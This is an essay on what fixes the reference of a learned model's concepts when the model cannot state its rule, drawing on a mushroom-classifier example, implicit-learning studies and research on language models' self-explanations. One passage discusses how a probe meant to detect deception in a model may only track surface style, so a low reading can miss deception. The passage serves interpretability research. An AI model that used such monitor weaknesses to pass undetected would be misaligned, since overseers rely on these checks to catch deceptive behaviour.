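# What fixes the reference of a learned model's concepts when it cannot state general rules

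## What it means for a classifier's concept to refer to something

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. Most classifiers now in use learned to do this from examples, without a programmer writing down the rule they follow. Such a program can sort nearly every case its makers try correctly and still provide no statement of what the cases in a category have in common. Philosophers of language and mind have long asked which things a word or thought refers to, and what makes it refer to those things and not to others. The same question applies to a classifier's concepts. When a person can define a concept, the definition is the obvious place to start, but if a learned model cannot give one, an inquirer has to start with something else, such as the model's answers on particular cases or the history that produced it.

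### Where a classifier might have a concept

To build an image classifier, an engineer starts with training data, a collection of photographs that a person, called the annotator, has labeled. The classifier is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called parameters. During training, an algorithm runs the photographs through the function, compares each output with the label, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, that people therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

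*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) gives the usual formal description. An input x passes through a series of layers. The input is the first list of numbers, h(0) = x, and each layer k turns the list it receives into a new one, h(k) = f_k(h(k−1)). These lists are the internal activations. The classifier head then turns the final list into one score per category, and the category with the highest score becomes the output label. With two categories, the label is a yes or a no about one particular case, which is a case verdict.

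Which part of a classifier might count as a concept depends on what concepts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main views of human concepts, and each points to a different part of the classifier. On the first, concepts are mental representations, roughly word-like items inside the thinker, and a classifier's nearest equivalent is a pattern of activations. On the second, concepts are abilities. The concept CAT might be the ability to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about cats. A classifier that outputs only a label can sort but cannot draw inferences. For example, it cannot conclude from "poisonous" that something should not be eaten. On the third, concepts are abstract objects, the meanings of words. This view directs attention to the word on the output, which the engineers chose and could replace with "class 7" without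 changing anything in the network.

Fields differ on what concept possession requires, that is, what a thinker or system must be able to do, or be like, to have a given concept. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts*, researchers who study animals often ask only whether behaviour generalises across a category, though some also want representations that go beyond what the animal can perceive. A good classifier easily meets the first standard but may well fail a philosopher's. We can ask about reference before settling which standard is right, because the question arises as soon as a system uses some internal state to sort new cases. We can then ask what it is sorting them by, and whether it ever sorts them wrongly. "The classifier's concept" can name that sorting ability together with the activations that carry it out, without implying that it amounts to what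 a person has.

The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* distinguishes the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the thing inside the network that does the representing, such as a single unit or a direction in the space of activations. The content is the thing outside the network that the vehicle stands for. Researchers use the word "feature" for both. Some well-known papers describe weights between features, so those features must be inside the network, but elsewhere in the same literature a feature is a dog's snout. A researcher can locate exactly the unit that drives the label "dog" and still not know whether it stands for dogs or, in the essay's example, for fluffy-looking things. Landau and Keren (2026) make a related criticism in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. They note that engineers use "representation" for any internal encoding that helps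 a model with its task, which works well enough for engineering but doesn't explain what fixes the encoding's content.

### The mushroom classifier

To illustrate the alternatives, suppose a company trains an image classifier on photographs of mushrooms from one region. Annotators use a good field guide to label each photograph "poisonous" or "not poisonous". Every poisonous mushroom in the photographs happens to have a red cap with pale warts, and none of the harmless ones do. The guide also lists a few poisonous species that look quite different, but the collection has no photographs of them. After training, the classifier's output matches the label on every photograph.

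The set of things a concept applies to is its extension. For the classifier's concept POISONOUS there are at least four candidate referents, that is, four properties or sets that one might take the concept to pick out:

- mushrooms that are toxic to people who eat them;
- mushrooms with the look that the toxic ones shared in the training photographs, a red cap with pale warts;
- mushrooms that the annotators would call poisonous;
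- whatever mushrooms the classifier marks "poisonous".

All four candidate referents agree on the training photographs. Suppose a forager in another forest then photographs a deadly white mushroom that the annotators would recognize from their guide. It has no red cap or warts, and the classifier marks it "not poisonous". If the concept refers to toxic mushrooms, or to those the annotators would call poisonous, that label is wrong. If it refers to mushrooms with the red, warty look, the label is correct. If it refers to whatever the classifier marks "poisonous", any label the classifier gave would be correct.

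A single yes-or-no case can only divide the four candidates into two groups, so a second mushroom is needed to distinguish them all. Suppose it is a harmless species with a red cap and pale warts, which the annotators would mistake for its toxic relative. The photographer's flash leaves glare on the cap, and the classifier marks the photograph "not poisonous".

| Candidate referent | Includes the white mushroom? | Includes the harmless red one? |
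|---|---|---|
| Toxic mushrooms | yes | no |
| Mushrooms with the training look | no | yes |
| Mushrooms the annotators would call poisonous | yes | yes |
| Mushrooms the classifier marks "poisonous" | no | no |

The candidate in the bottom row needs a little theory, even though it seems to need none. The network takes in photographs, which are arrays of pixel values, while the extension contains mushrooms. The same red mushroom might be classified the opposite way if it were photographed without the flash. So "whatever the classifier marks" has to mean something like "whatever it would mark in a standard photograph", and somebody has to decide what a standard photograph is.

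Two candidates can have the same extension and still differ in meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Assume that the animals with hearts are exactly the animals with kidneys. Then "has a heart" and "has a kidney" share an extension, but they differ in meaning, since there could have been a creature with one organ and not the other. This difference is captured by a concept's intension, a function that gives its extension for each way the world might be. Now imagine an island where the toxic mushrooms are exactly the red, warty ones. No specimen on the island could distinguish the toxicity candidate from the look candidate. Their intensions still differ, because a toxic species with a brown cap might have evolved there. Determining which of the two the concept picks out therefore requires considering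 possible mushrooms as well as actual ones.

### Three ways of being unable to state the rule

The mushroom classifier cannot state its rule because it has no language and outputs only two scores. We cannot infer from this whether its verdicts follow a simple rule, a complicated one or something in between.

A chatbot that accepts pictures, unlike a classifier that only sorts them, can try to articulate a general rule when asked why it called a mushroom poisonous. But it may say only that "it looks dangerous", or it may give a false rule, citing the gills when its verdicts depend on the colour of the cap. People often have the same difficulty. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation*, which defends the philosopher David Lewis's account of belief and desire, compares the principles by which people make sense of one another to the grammar of their language, since people follow both but would have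 trouble stating them correctly. Lewis thought it enough that a person could recognise such a principle as something he had believed all along, once somebody else had formulated and explained it. This requires less than articulating the principle but more than merely sorting examples, and a model with language might manage it. However, a model's assent to a rule that a researcher offers is another output, and it can be wrong in the same ways as the model's own account.

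It may also be that no short rule exists for anyone to state. On the classical theory of concepts, a concept has a definition that gives necessary and sufficient conditions, as BACHELOR supposedly has "unmarried man". The theory has an obvious appeal, because the same definition would explain how people acquire the concept, how they sort cases with it and what it refers to. Psychologists and philosophers have put it under heavy pressure over recent decades, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, and if tidy definitions are scarce for ordinary human concepts there is little reason to expect them in a trained network. In a strict sense a rule always exists, since the parameters spell out a definite function from photographs to verdicts. But a rule that runs to millions of numbers is not one that a person could state, or hold up against a mushroom in a wood. (A set can have perfectly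 sharp boundaries without having a short description, so the lack of a short rule does not by itself mean that the concept has no definite extension.)

If a model fails to state its rule only because it lacks language or articulates the rule badly, an outside observer may succeed. After testing the model on a few hundred photographs, a researcher might write down "red cap with pale warts" and predict nearly every classification from it. The model need not contain the rule in that form. Daniel Dennett gives the example of a chess computer that can sensibly be described as thinking it should get its queen out early, although its programmers know that it contains no representation with that content.

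Even a rule that perfectly predicted the classifier's verdicts would not settle what its concept refers to. A doctor who recognises measles by the rash has a concept of the disease, not the rash. Likewise, the classifier might use the red cap to identify toxic mushrooms, or its concept might only be of red caps.

### What makes it true, and how anyone could find out

If the classifier's POISONOUS refers to toxic mushrooms, some fact must make it refer to them and not to another candidate. This is a reference-fixing fact. Philosophers distinguish finding such facts from describing what symbols mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates a semantic theory, which assigns meanings to symbols, from a metasemantic theory, which explains why they have those meanings. It compares this to the difference between describing a community's table manners and explaining what about the community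 makes those its manners.

The metasemantic question is what determines meaning, which is easy to confuse with how we could find out what someone means. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an investigator who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and how he would have behaved in other circumstances, and who has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis warns that the investigator is only a way of dramatising the question of how the physical facts determine the facts about meaning. The limits of real investigators' data, patience and memory are therefore irrelevant. He assumes that two Karls who were physically alike in every respect could not differ in what they mean, without assuming that the physical facts always single out one answer. Where they don't, the meaning is indeterminate, and even unlimited evidence would not settle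 it.

For the classifier too, what fixes a concept's reference is a separate question from what counts as evidence about it. Suppose someone edits the photograph of the white mushroom to give it a red cap with pale warts, and the verdict changes to "poisonous". This counterfactual probe is good evidence that the look of the cap drives the verdict, but it doesn't settle whether the classifier's sensitivity to caps makes its concept refer to red, warty mushrooms. The training labels may already have tied the concept to toxicity, in which case the probe has only exposed a poor method of detecting it. Conversely, if training history fixes the reference, it does so even when the company has deleted the photographs and nobody can reconstruct what was in them. Proposed reference-fixers for learned concepts include verdicts, internal structure, training history, the practices of users and the natural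 divisions in the world. Any of these might be excellent evidence about reference without determining it.

### Relying on a label, or on a unit

When the screen shows "not poisonous" for a deadly white mushroom, it may matter little to the forager whether the classifier was wrong about toxicity or right about red caps. His safety depends on how closely its labels track toxicity in the wood where he is standing, which can be measured without a theory of reference. But by reading the label as information about toxicity, he has already chosen one candidate for what the concept refers to. The company's accuracy figures don't support that choice, because they come from photographs for which every candidate gives the same label. The candidates give different labels outside the training distribution, the range and frequency of cases from which the training data came. What the concept refers to also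 affects whom to blame and what to repair. If it refers to toxic mushrooms, the company should train a better classifier, because this one makes errors. The classifier works if the concept refers to red, warty mushrooms, and the company has printed the wrong word on the screen.

Researchers who look inside models face a version of the forager's problem, with less to check against. A safety team might report that "this unit detects deception" because its activation is high on the deceptive passages in a test set and low on the honest ones. Here too the unit might stand for deception, for the style the deceptive passages shared, for what the annotators would call deceptive, or only for whatever activates it. If it stands for the style, a low reading on a passage in a new style does not show that the passage is honest. Barez and colleagues stress that researchers must be careful about what they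 conclude from the mere presence of information in a network, and this example shows why. On the most permissive notion of representation described in *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a state represents anything it reliably correlates with, so a brain cell that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, all at once.

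More elaborate tests can have the same problem. Iterative Null Space Projection, for example, removes from a network's activations the directions that a simple linear decoder could use to read off some property. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) cites Harding's argument that this technique fails to distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from a confounding one. For the deception unit, the confounder could be the shared style of the test passages.

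Knowing what a concept refers to would not tell the safety team everything they want to know. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that the concepts "kill" and "humans" can both be active whether a system is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A unit that stood for deception might be active because the model was about to deceive somebody, or because a user had asked it to summarise a spy novel.

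## Evidence that models sort cases by rules they cannot state

Long before language models, psychologists studied people who could sort cases but not explain how they did it. In *Implicit Learning of Artificial Grammars* (1967), Arthur Reber had volunteers memorise strings of letters. The strings came from a small diagram of points joined by arrows, each labelled with a letter, and any route from the entrance to the exit spelled an acceptable string. Reber told the volunteers only afterwards that the strings followed rules, then asked them to sort new strings by whether they obeyed those rules. They got about 79% right, where guessing would have given 50%, but they could say very little about the rules.

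Reber concluded that his participants had learned the grammar unconsciously. Critics doubted that the knowledge was unconscious, and some also doubted that it was knowledge of the grammar. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984), in *A Case of Syntactical Learning and Judgment*, asked people to mark the letters that made each string acceptable or unacceptable. Treated as rough rules, the marks were accurate enough to account for how well the same people sorted the strings. Reber and his colleagues replied that the request may have led people to invent reasons for judgments they had made by feel. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, showed some people only pairs of letters from the grammar, and these people sorted new strings almost as well as people who had studied whole strings. Someone who remembers which pairs came up often and which never did can sort many strings without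 having learned a grammar.

People may also be able to state part of what they use to sort cases. Mathews, Buss and colleagues (1989), in *Role of Implicit and Explicit Processes in Learning From Examples*, had learners pause now and then to explain to an unseen partner how to sort the strings. Partners who worked from the explanations alone did better than chance but worse than the learners.

Large language models, which learn by predicting text, can do similar laboratory tasks. In one, people see objects that vary in size, colour and shape, and learn from feedback which ones are "wudsy". The hidden rule might be "blue or small, but not both". Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, replaced the pictures with phrases and gave the task to several language models. The models fitted human behaviour at least as well as the best earlier account,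 a family of statistical models that build rules from operators such as "and", "or" and "not". But the two kinds of model make different predictions about which rules a learner infers, so Loo and colleagues doubt that a language model simply carries out the same procedure. A language model can evidently learn a logically structured distinction from labelled cases, but it may not use the experimenter's formula to sort them.

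### Rules that the experimenters chose

An experimenter usually has no correct statement of a learner's rule to compare with the learner's own attempt. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, avoided this problem by choosing the rules themselves. Their dataset, ArticulateRules, has 29 templates, or rule functions, for rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit". Each case is a string of five lower-case words or numbers, labelled True or False. The model sees a few dozen labelled strings and has to label one more.

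Ordinary strings often fit several rules. If every string labelled True contains "dog", the rule might or might not cover "DOG". The paper therefore uses 15 kinds of adversarial input, which alter a string in ways that distinguish the intended rule from similar ones. One kind replaces a word with a synonym, such as "bush" with "shrub". Others misspell the key word or put a space in the middle of it.

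To test articulation, the authors show the model labelled strings and ask for the rule in its own words. A person or another language model then judges whether the answer means the same as the intended rule. An answer that differs from the intended rule still counts as correct if it describes the model's own verdicts on a wide range of ordinary and adversarial strings. In an easier version, the model only has to choose the right rule from two options. The authors scored each model on the three rule functions for which it sorted ordinary strings best, with these average results:

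| Model | Ordinary strings sorted correctly | Adversarial strings sorted correctly | Right rule chosen from two | Rule stated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |

GPT-3's results are the clearest example of a model sorting cases without stating the rule. It sorted about nine in ten adversarial strings correctly but almost never stated the rule, and it did no better than chance when choosing between a right and a wrong answer. Curie's 1% is weaker evidence because Curie mislabelled nearly a quarter of the adversarial strings, so it may not have been following the intended rule.

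GPT-4's 72% is hard to interpret for a different reason. The labelled strings were in the prompt when it stated the rule, so it could have inferred the rule from them without drawing on whatever had produced its own labels. Sherburn and colleagues accept that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for faithful self-explanation.

They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on this one task, training it further on ordinary and then adversarial strings. It then sorted more than 90% of both kinds correctly on ten rules, but did not correctly state the rule in any of the 200 instances they tried. They then trained it on correct explanations of nine of the rules and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each rule. It still scored 0% on seven of the ten, and passed 15% on only one.

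However, the model's own rules only approximated the intended ones. When the researchers left strings with inserted spaces out of training and tested the model on them, its accuracy passed 90% on only six rules. On strings in unfamiliar formatting, it passed 90% on only three. Even perfect agreement would not have settled which rule the model followed. As the paper notes, a model could match "contains the word 'lizard'" on every test and yet be using "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word.

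Most of this work dates from before June 2023, and the models it used are now several generations old. The paper also acknowledges that training GPT-3 to explain itself may have needed more effort. Still, the rules were short enough for a child to state, and the model sorted cases by something close to them but could not state them.

### Asking what would have changed the verdict

In 2025 several groups asked models to alter a case so that the model's verdict would change, a smaller task than stating its whole rule. Researchers call the altered case a self-generated counterfactual explanation, and they check it by giving it to the same model in a fresh conversation.

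Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, ran this check on seven models. In one example, a Llama model solved a word problem about a box of sweets that ends up weighing 16 pounds, then was asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed the starting weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. Given the revised problem on its own, the model answered 26.

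On school mathematics like this, most of the models hit their own target less than 10% of the time. On film reviews, where they had to reverse the reviewer's verdict, six of the seven succeeded in more than 80% of cases. Neither result is much evidence about self-knowledge, because the failures in mathematics may be arithmetic errors, and anyone can turn a positive review into a negative one without knowing anything particular about the model that will classify it.

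Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, therefore measured how small a change the models could find. In one of their three tasks, a model judges from a person's age and education whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. There are only 1,920 combinations, so the authors could collect the model's verdict on every one and see exactly where "no" turned into "yes". If z is the original case, z′ the model's altered case and z* the nearest case with the opposite verdict, the overshoot is

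d(z, z′) − d(z, z*),

where d is a distance scaled so that cases at opposite extremes of the dataset are 1 apart.

When asked simply for a counterfactual, the seven models nearly always gave one that worked, but they usually changed far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but when it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. Such an extreme counterfactual reveals little about which changes would have been enough.

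When asked for the smallest change that would flip the verdict, the models tended to change too little. On the income task, the share of altered cases that flipped the verdict fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest sufficient change only about 15% of the time.

Mayne and colleagues looked for less damaging explanations. They reworded the income question 50 times for one model and found that its boundary hardly moved. The reasoning models among the seven, which write out their working before they answer, could also compare distances almost without error. But in 30 samples of working from one of these, DeepSeek-R1 70B, the researchers found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own verdict. The text often referred to the boundary of some external model. Instructing DeepSeek-R1 70B to predict its own verdicts raised its success rate only from 21%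 to 23%.

It is not known whether this limitation is permanent. The paper notes that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation, so a different training objective might help. General ability alone didn't seem to help, since the paper reports no clear relation between overall strength and performance on the task among these seven models, which have since been superseded.

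Explanations in ordinary prose can be tested similarly. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests explanations for counterfactual simulatability, which is whether a reader can use an explanation to predict the model's answers to related questions. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. The reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misdescribed whatever the model based its answers on. The models tested often failed in this way, and the explanations that people found more plausible were no better for prediction. Mathews's experiment with unseen partners had tested human explanations in much the same way.

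### Good performance without a stated rule

A model that performs well but cannot state the rule may have a rule it cannot put into words, or it may have no such rule. Hero's Journey, a text adventure that Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) built as a test, gives some evidence for the second possibility. The player has to defeat a guardian with the right weapon, which depends on the guardian's class and role. The game does not state the rule, but records of earlier adventures contain enough information to infer it. In one version, class determines the weapon's size and role determines its colour. Zheng, Misra and colleagues measure how efficiently the player succeeds, and separately ask the player to state the rule, scoring the answer from 0 to 2.

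Six models played, including the lightweight GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash. Across the 48 model-task pairs, better statements of the rule tended to accompany better play (a rank correlation of 0.54). The correlation for people was 0.85, though Zheng and colleagues had only seven participants and treat their human results as indicative. People who missed the rule generally played badly, but on some tasks models whose statements scored close to zero played reasonably well.

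The paper attributes some of this success to copying. On one task, models did better when they had seen only some of the records, and worse once the records were complete enough to determine the rule. Their success rate closely tracked that of a player picking at random among the weapons mentioned in the records. With few records, there were few weapons to choose from, and one was often right. Perruchet and Pacteau had raised the same possibility about letter pairs. If a model is copying, it isn't using the rule, so its failure to state the rule is not a failure of articulation.

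Even when a model does use a rule, its reports may come from partly separate mechanisms. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave small language models an object's colour and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. They then searched the activations for subspaces (groups of directions) whose contents they could replace with those from another example.

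In Qwen2.5-3B, replacing the contents of one subspace always changed the colour the model reported and never changed who received the object. Replacing the contents of another subspace always changed the recipient, but changed the reported colour in only 32% of cases. The experimenters could therefore make the model report one colour while sorting by another. The two subspaces were less separate in Falcon3, where altering the one for reports also changed the recipient about half the time. A third model applied the sorting rule too poorly to be worth testing. Because the prompt stated the rule, the experiment tested only how the model reports a single value, the colour. But if newly learned rules work similarly, a model could follow one reliably and still misreport it.

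### Models that do describe what they have learned

Other experiments have found accurate self-descriptions. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained language models to predict properties of their own hypothetical behaviour. They predicted these better than other models trained on the same data, and adjusted their predictions after their behaviour was changed. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although nothing in the conversation indicated this.

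Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, see limits in both results. A model could predict its own answer by working it out and reading off the relevant property, without revealing anything about why it answers that way. A broad tendency, such as a tendency to take risks, is also far less detailed than a rule.

Their own experiment asks for more detail. They invented 100 characters, each with a decision to make, such as which of two flats to buy. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each character had five randomly chosen weights w₁ to w₅, anywhere from −100 to +100. The character prefers whichever option o has the higher score

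w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + … + w₅o₅,

where o₁ to o₅ are its values on the five attributes. The authors fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character and never included the weights themselves. Because the weights were random, common sense was no guide to them. A character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

The fine-tuned models made new choices much as the characters would have. When asked in separate conversations how heavily they were weighing each attribute, they reported weights that correlated with those implied by their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, the correlations were close to zero. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half, and the correlations rose to about 0.75. This training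 also improved the models' reports of weights they already used for characters outside the fine-tuning data. Plunkett and colleagues put the best correlation so far in studies of people at about 0.80.

This is evidence that a model can sometimes put into words what it has learned from examples, even though a fine-tuned GPT-3 failed to do so on ArticulateRules. But a correlation of 0.54 accounts for less than a third of the variation in the weights, and the researchers supplied the form of the rule by asking for a number for each attribute. They leave open whether the models introspected at all, since training a model to choose by certain weights might also train it to report them.

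The results are compatible with those of Mayne and colleagues. A model might report that floor area matters about twice as much as ceiling height and still misplace the point at which its verdict changes. A minimal counterfactual is correct only if it locates that point exactly, whereas a correlation can be high even if the model is only roughly right about what matters most.

### Correct definitions and wrong verdicts

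Models can also state a rule correctly but fail to apply it. In an example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the words did not rhyme.

The paper uses a simple formal account to explain why this is surprising. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that takes any relevant string, such as a proposed definition or example, and returns 1 if it counts the string as valid and 0 if not. The correct interpretation is f*. F_h is the set of interpretations that people hold, some of them mistaken. A keystone is a minimal set of strings S such that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on every string in S must be f*.

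A keystone is a set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they understand the concept. Keystones exist because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write bad ones, so asking for a definition exposes the mistake. A good definition is therefore usually enough to show that a person understands. A language model, however, may interpret a concept in a way that no person would. If it answers the keystone questions correctly but gets other cases wrong, "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" calls this potemkin understanding, after the villages with sham facades.

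To see how common this is, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When asked to write a new example of a concept they had defined correctly, or to edit an existing one, they failed about 40% of the time. When asked to judge whether an example fell under the concept, they misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples. The reported failure rate for that task is 0.55, but on a scale where 1 stands for guessing, which is wrong half the time.

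Some of these examples are debatable. For the psychological biases, expert annotators labelled posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and misjudging a disputed case of the sunk cost fallacy is a less serious error than failing to rhyme. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Still, the experiment establishes that a definition good enough to show that a student understands a concept is not, on the same grounds, enough to show that a model does.

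### Whether to trust the statement or the verdicts

Models can define some concepts that they misapply and apply some rules that they cannot state, perhaps because of what their training text contained. Textbooks and websites are full of definitions of a haiku or a Nash equilibrium, so a model trained on them can produce one however well or badly it sorts examples. No such text defined the rules that GPT-3 picked up from labelled strings. If this explanation is right, a fluent definition of a familiar term is weak evidence about how a model will apply it, and failure to state a newly learned rule is weak evidence that the model is sorting cases without one.

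When the rule a model states conflicts with how it classifies cases, there is good reason to trust the classifications as evidence of the rule it follows. A stated rule implies what the model will do, so if the model does something else, the statement is false. For example, if a chatbot says it classifies mushrooms by their gills, that is a hypothesis we can test by giving it mushrooms to classify.

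But this argument is about predicting behaviour, and it may not apply to what the model's concept refers to. Suppose a model defines "slant rhyme" correctly and then misclassifies a quarter of the examples. We could take its verdicts to fix the reference, so that its concept covers an odd assortment of word pairs, or we could take its definition to fix the reference, so that the concept is of slant rhyme and the model often misapplies it. We usually take the second view of a student who can define Pareto optimality but makes a mistake in an exercise, partly because the student will correct the answer when shown the definition. GPT-4o did something a little like that when it recognised that its own words did not rhyme.

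That recognition was also a verdict, and it conflicted with the word the model had just chosen. Verdicts can conflict in less obvious ways too. In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.3 70B revised mathematics problems so that each would have a target answer. It then gave that answer on 13% of the revised problems when the earlier conversation was not in its context, and on 61% of the same problems when it was. Anyone who identifies a model's concept by its verdicts therefore has to specify the conditions under which a verdict counts.

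## The view that verdicts on cases are enough

The philosophers David Chalmers and Frank Jackson argue in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (2001) that a person who has a concept can usually work out what falls under it in a scenario, if the scenario is described fully enough. The person need not be able to define the concept, which may not have a definition. The paper is mainly about whether physics could explain consciousness, but its account of concepts is independent of that question. If the account also holds for learned models, a model that cannot state its rule may still have a concept with a definite reference.

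### Knowledge without a definition

Many philosophers once took knowledge to be justified true belief. Edmund Gettier showed that this was wrong with short stories, and Chalmers and Jackson build their case on one of them. In it, Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford. He has no idea where Brown is, but he infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. In fact, Jones does not own a Ford and Brown is in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified and true, yet he does not seem to know it, because he is right only by luck.

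Let G be the story, and let K be the statement that Smith does not know that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. The argument is as follows.

1. The conditional "if G, then K" is a priori, which means that a person can be justified in believing it without evidence from experience. Someone who has the concept of knowledge only needs to think the story through.
2. Four decades of attempts had produced no definition of knowledge that escaped counterexamples.
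3. The justification for the conditional therefore does not depend on a definition.

Philosophers use verdicts on cases to judge definitions, rather than the reverse. They reject a proposed definition of knowledge because it gives the wrong answer about somebody like Smith. Chalmers and Jackson argue that the same test applies to any partial rule readers might rely on instead, such as that a belief inferred solely from a false belief is not knowledge. They add that the list of partial rules seems to have no end. If it had one, somebody could have turned it into a definition.

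Chalmers and Jackson generalise from this example to application conditionals, which have the form "if E, then C", where E describes a scenario and C states what the concept applies to in it. E must not use the concept itself or a near-synonym, or the conditional would be trivial. E must also contain enough information for someone who has the concept to infer C. "If a glass contains H2O, it contains water" is not an application conditional, because a person could have the concept of water and still need chemistry to find this out. But if E also describes how H2O behaves, what it looks like and where it occurs, Chalmers and Jackson think that anyone who has the concept can conclude, without further evidence, that H2O is water.

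The application conditionals for all the different scenarios pair each scenario with an extension, so together they define an intension. A philosopher who works through many scenarios may notice regularities and write down a formula that approximates the intension, then a longer one that comes closer. Nothing guarantees that any finite formula will match it exactly. (Jackson is more hopeful about this than Chalmers.)

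### Water, Gödel and Neptune

The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Philosophers usually judge that XYZ is not water. But if chemists discovered that the liquid in our own lakes and taps had been XYZ all along, we would conclude that water is XYZ. The two verdicts are compatible because we reach the first by assuming that our own lakes contain H2O and the second by supposing that they contain XYZ.

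Brigandt (2013), in *A Critique of David Chalmers' and Frank Jackson's Account of Concepts*, sets out a notation that keeps them apart. I(V, W) is a concept's extension in world W, on the assumption that V describes the actual world. Take one world whose lakes hold H2O and another whose lakes hold XYZ. The verdicts on the liquid in the lakes are then:

| If our own world turns out to be | Liquid in the H2O world's lakes | Liquid in the XYZ world's lakes |
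|---|---|---|
| the H2O world | water | not water |
| the XYZ world | not water | water |

Application conditionals give the diagonal from top left to bottom right, I(V, V), where the world we are judging is also the one we assume to be actual. The top row shows how the philosopher Saul Kripke could hold that water is necessarily H2O even though nobody could have known this a priori.

This distinction matters when questioning a language model about XYZ. "If it turns out that our lakes contain XYZ, is XYZ water?" and "If our lakes had contained XYZ, would they have contained water?" call for opposite answers, so a model that answers yes to one and no to the other has not contradicted itself.

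Kripke argued that speakers do not fix the reference of a name by associating a description with it. "Gödel", for example, does not mean "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". Kripke imagined that a man named Schmidt had proved the theorem, and that his friend Gödel had stolen and published it. If that turned out to be true, he suggested, "Gödel" would still refer to the friend and not to Schmidt. Chalmers and Jackson accept this verdict and point out that Kripke reached it by supposing a scenario to be actual and asking whom the name would then pick out. The verdict that counts against the description is therefore itself an application conditional.

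Two people may use the same name with different application conditionals. The astronomer Leverrier might use "Neptune" for whatever planet disturbs the orbit of Uranus, while his wife knows only that it is something in the sky her husband is looking for. Leverrier could identify Neptune from a full account of the orbits, but his wife would also need to know what he had in mind. Chalmers and Jackson therefore allow a conditional to be a priori for one speaker and not for another.

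### Applying the conditions to models

Chalmers and Jackson claim this ability only for thinkers who have sufficient information, reason adequately, and do not defer to other people in using the word. They also limit the claim to scenarios that are not too remote. How well a model meets these conditions depends a good deal on its inputs, as comparing the mushroom classifier with a language model shows.

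Their upper limit on the information a thinker might need includes a complete physical description of the world, a description of everybody's experiences, a statement that there is nothing more, and a marker for where and when the thinker is. No human could take all this in, so they imagine a computer that stores it and lets its user inspect any region.

The mushroom classifier's only input is one photograph. If p(s) is the photograph that a specimen would produce in scenario s, and f is the function that the network computes, then the classifier's verdict is f(p(s)). A brown mushroom might be toxic in scenario s₁ and harmless in s₂ but look the same in both. Then p(s₁) = p(s₂), so f(p(s₁)) = f(p(s₂)), and the classifier will give the same verdict in both scenarios however well the company trains it.

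The classifier may have a concept of toxic mushrooms but lack the information to apply it, or its concept may be of a certain look, in which case the photograph is all the information it needs. Chalmers and Jackson's account does not help us choose between these possibilities, because information is sufficient only relative to a concept, and the classifier's concept is what we are trying to identify. A person with the same photograph might ask for a laboratory test, which would suggest that she cared about more than the look, but the classifier cannot give us this kind of evidence because it cannot ask for anything.

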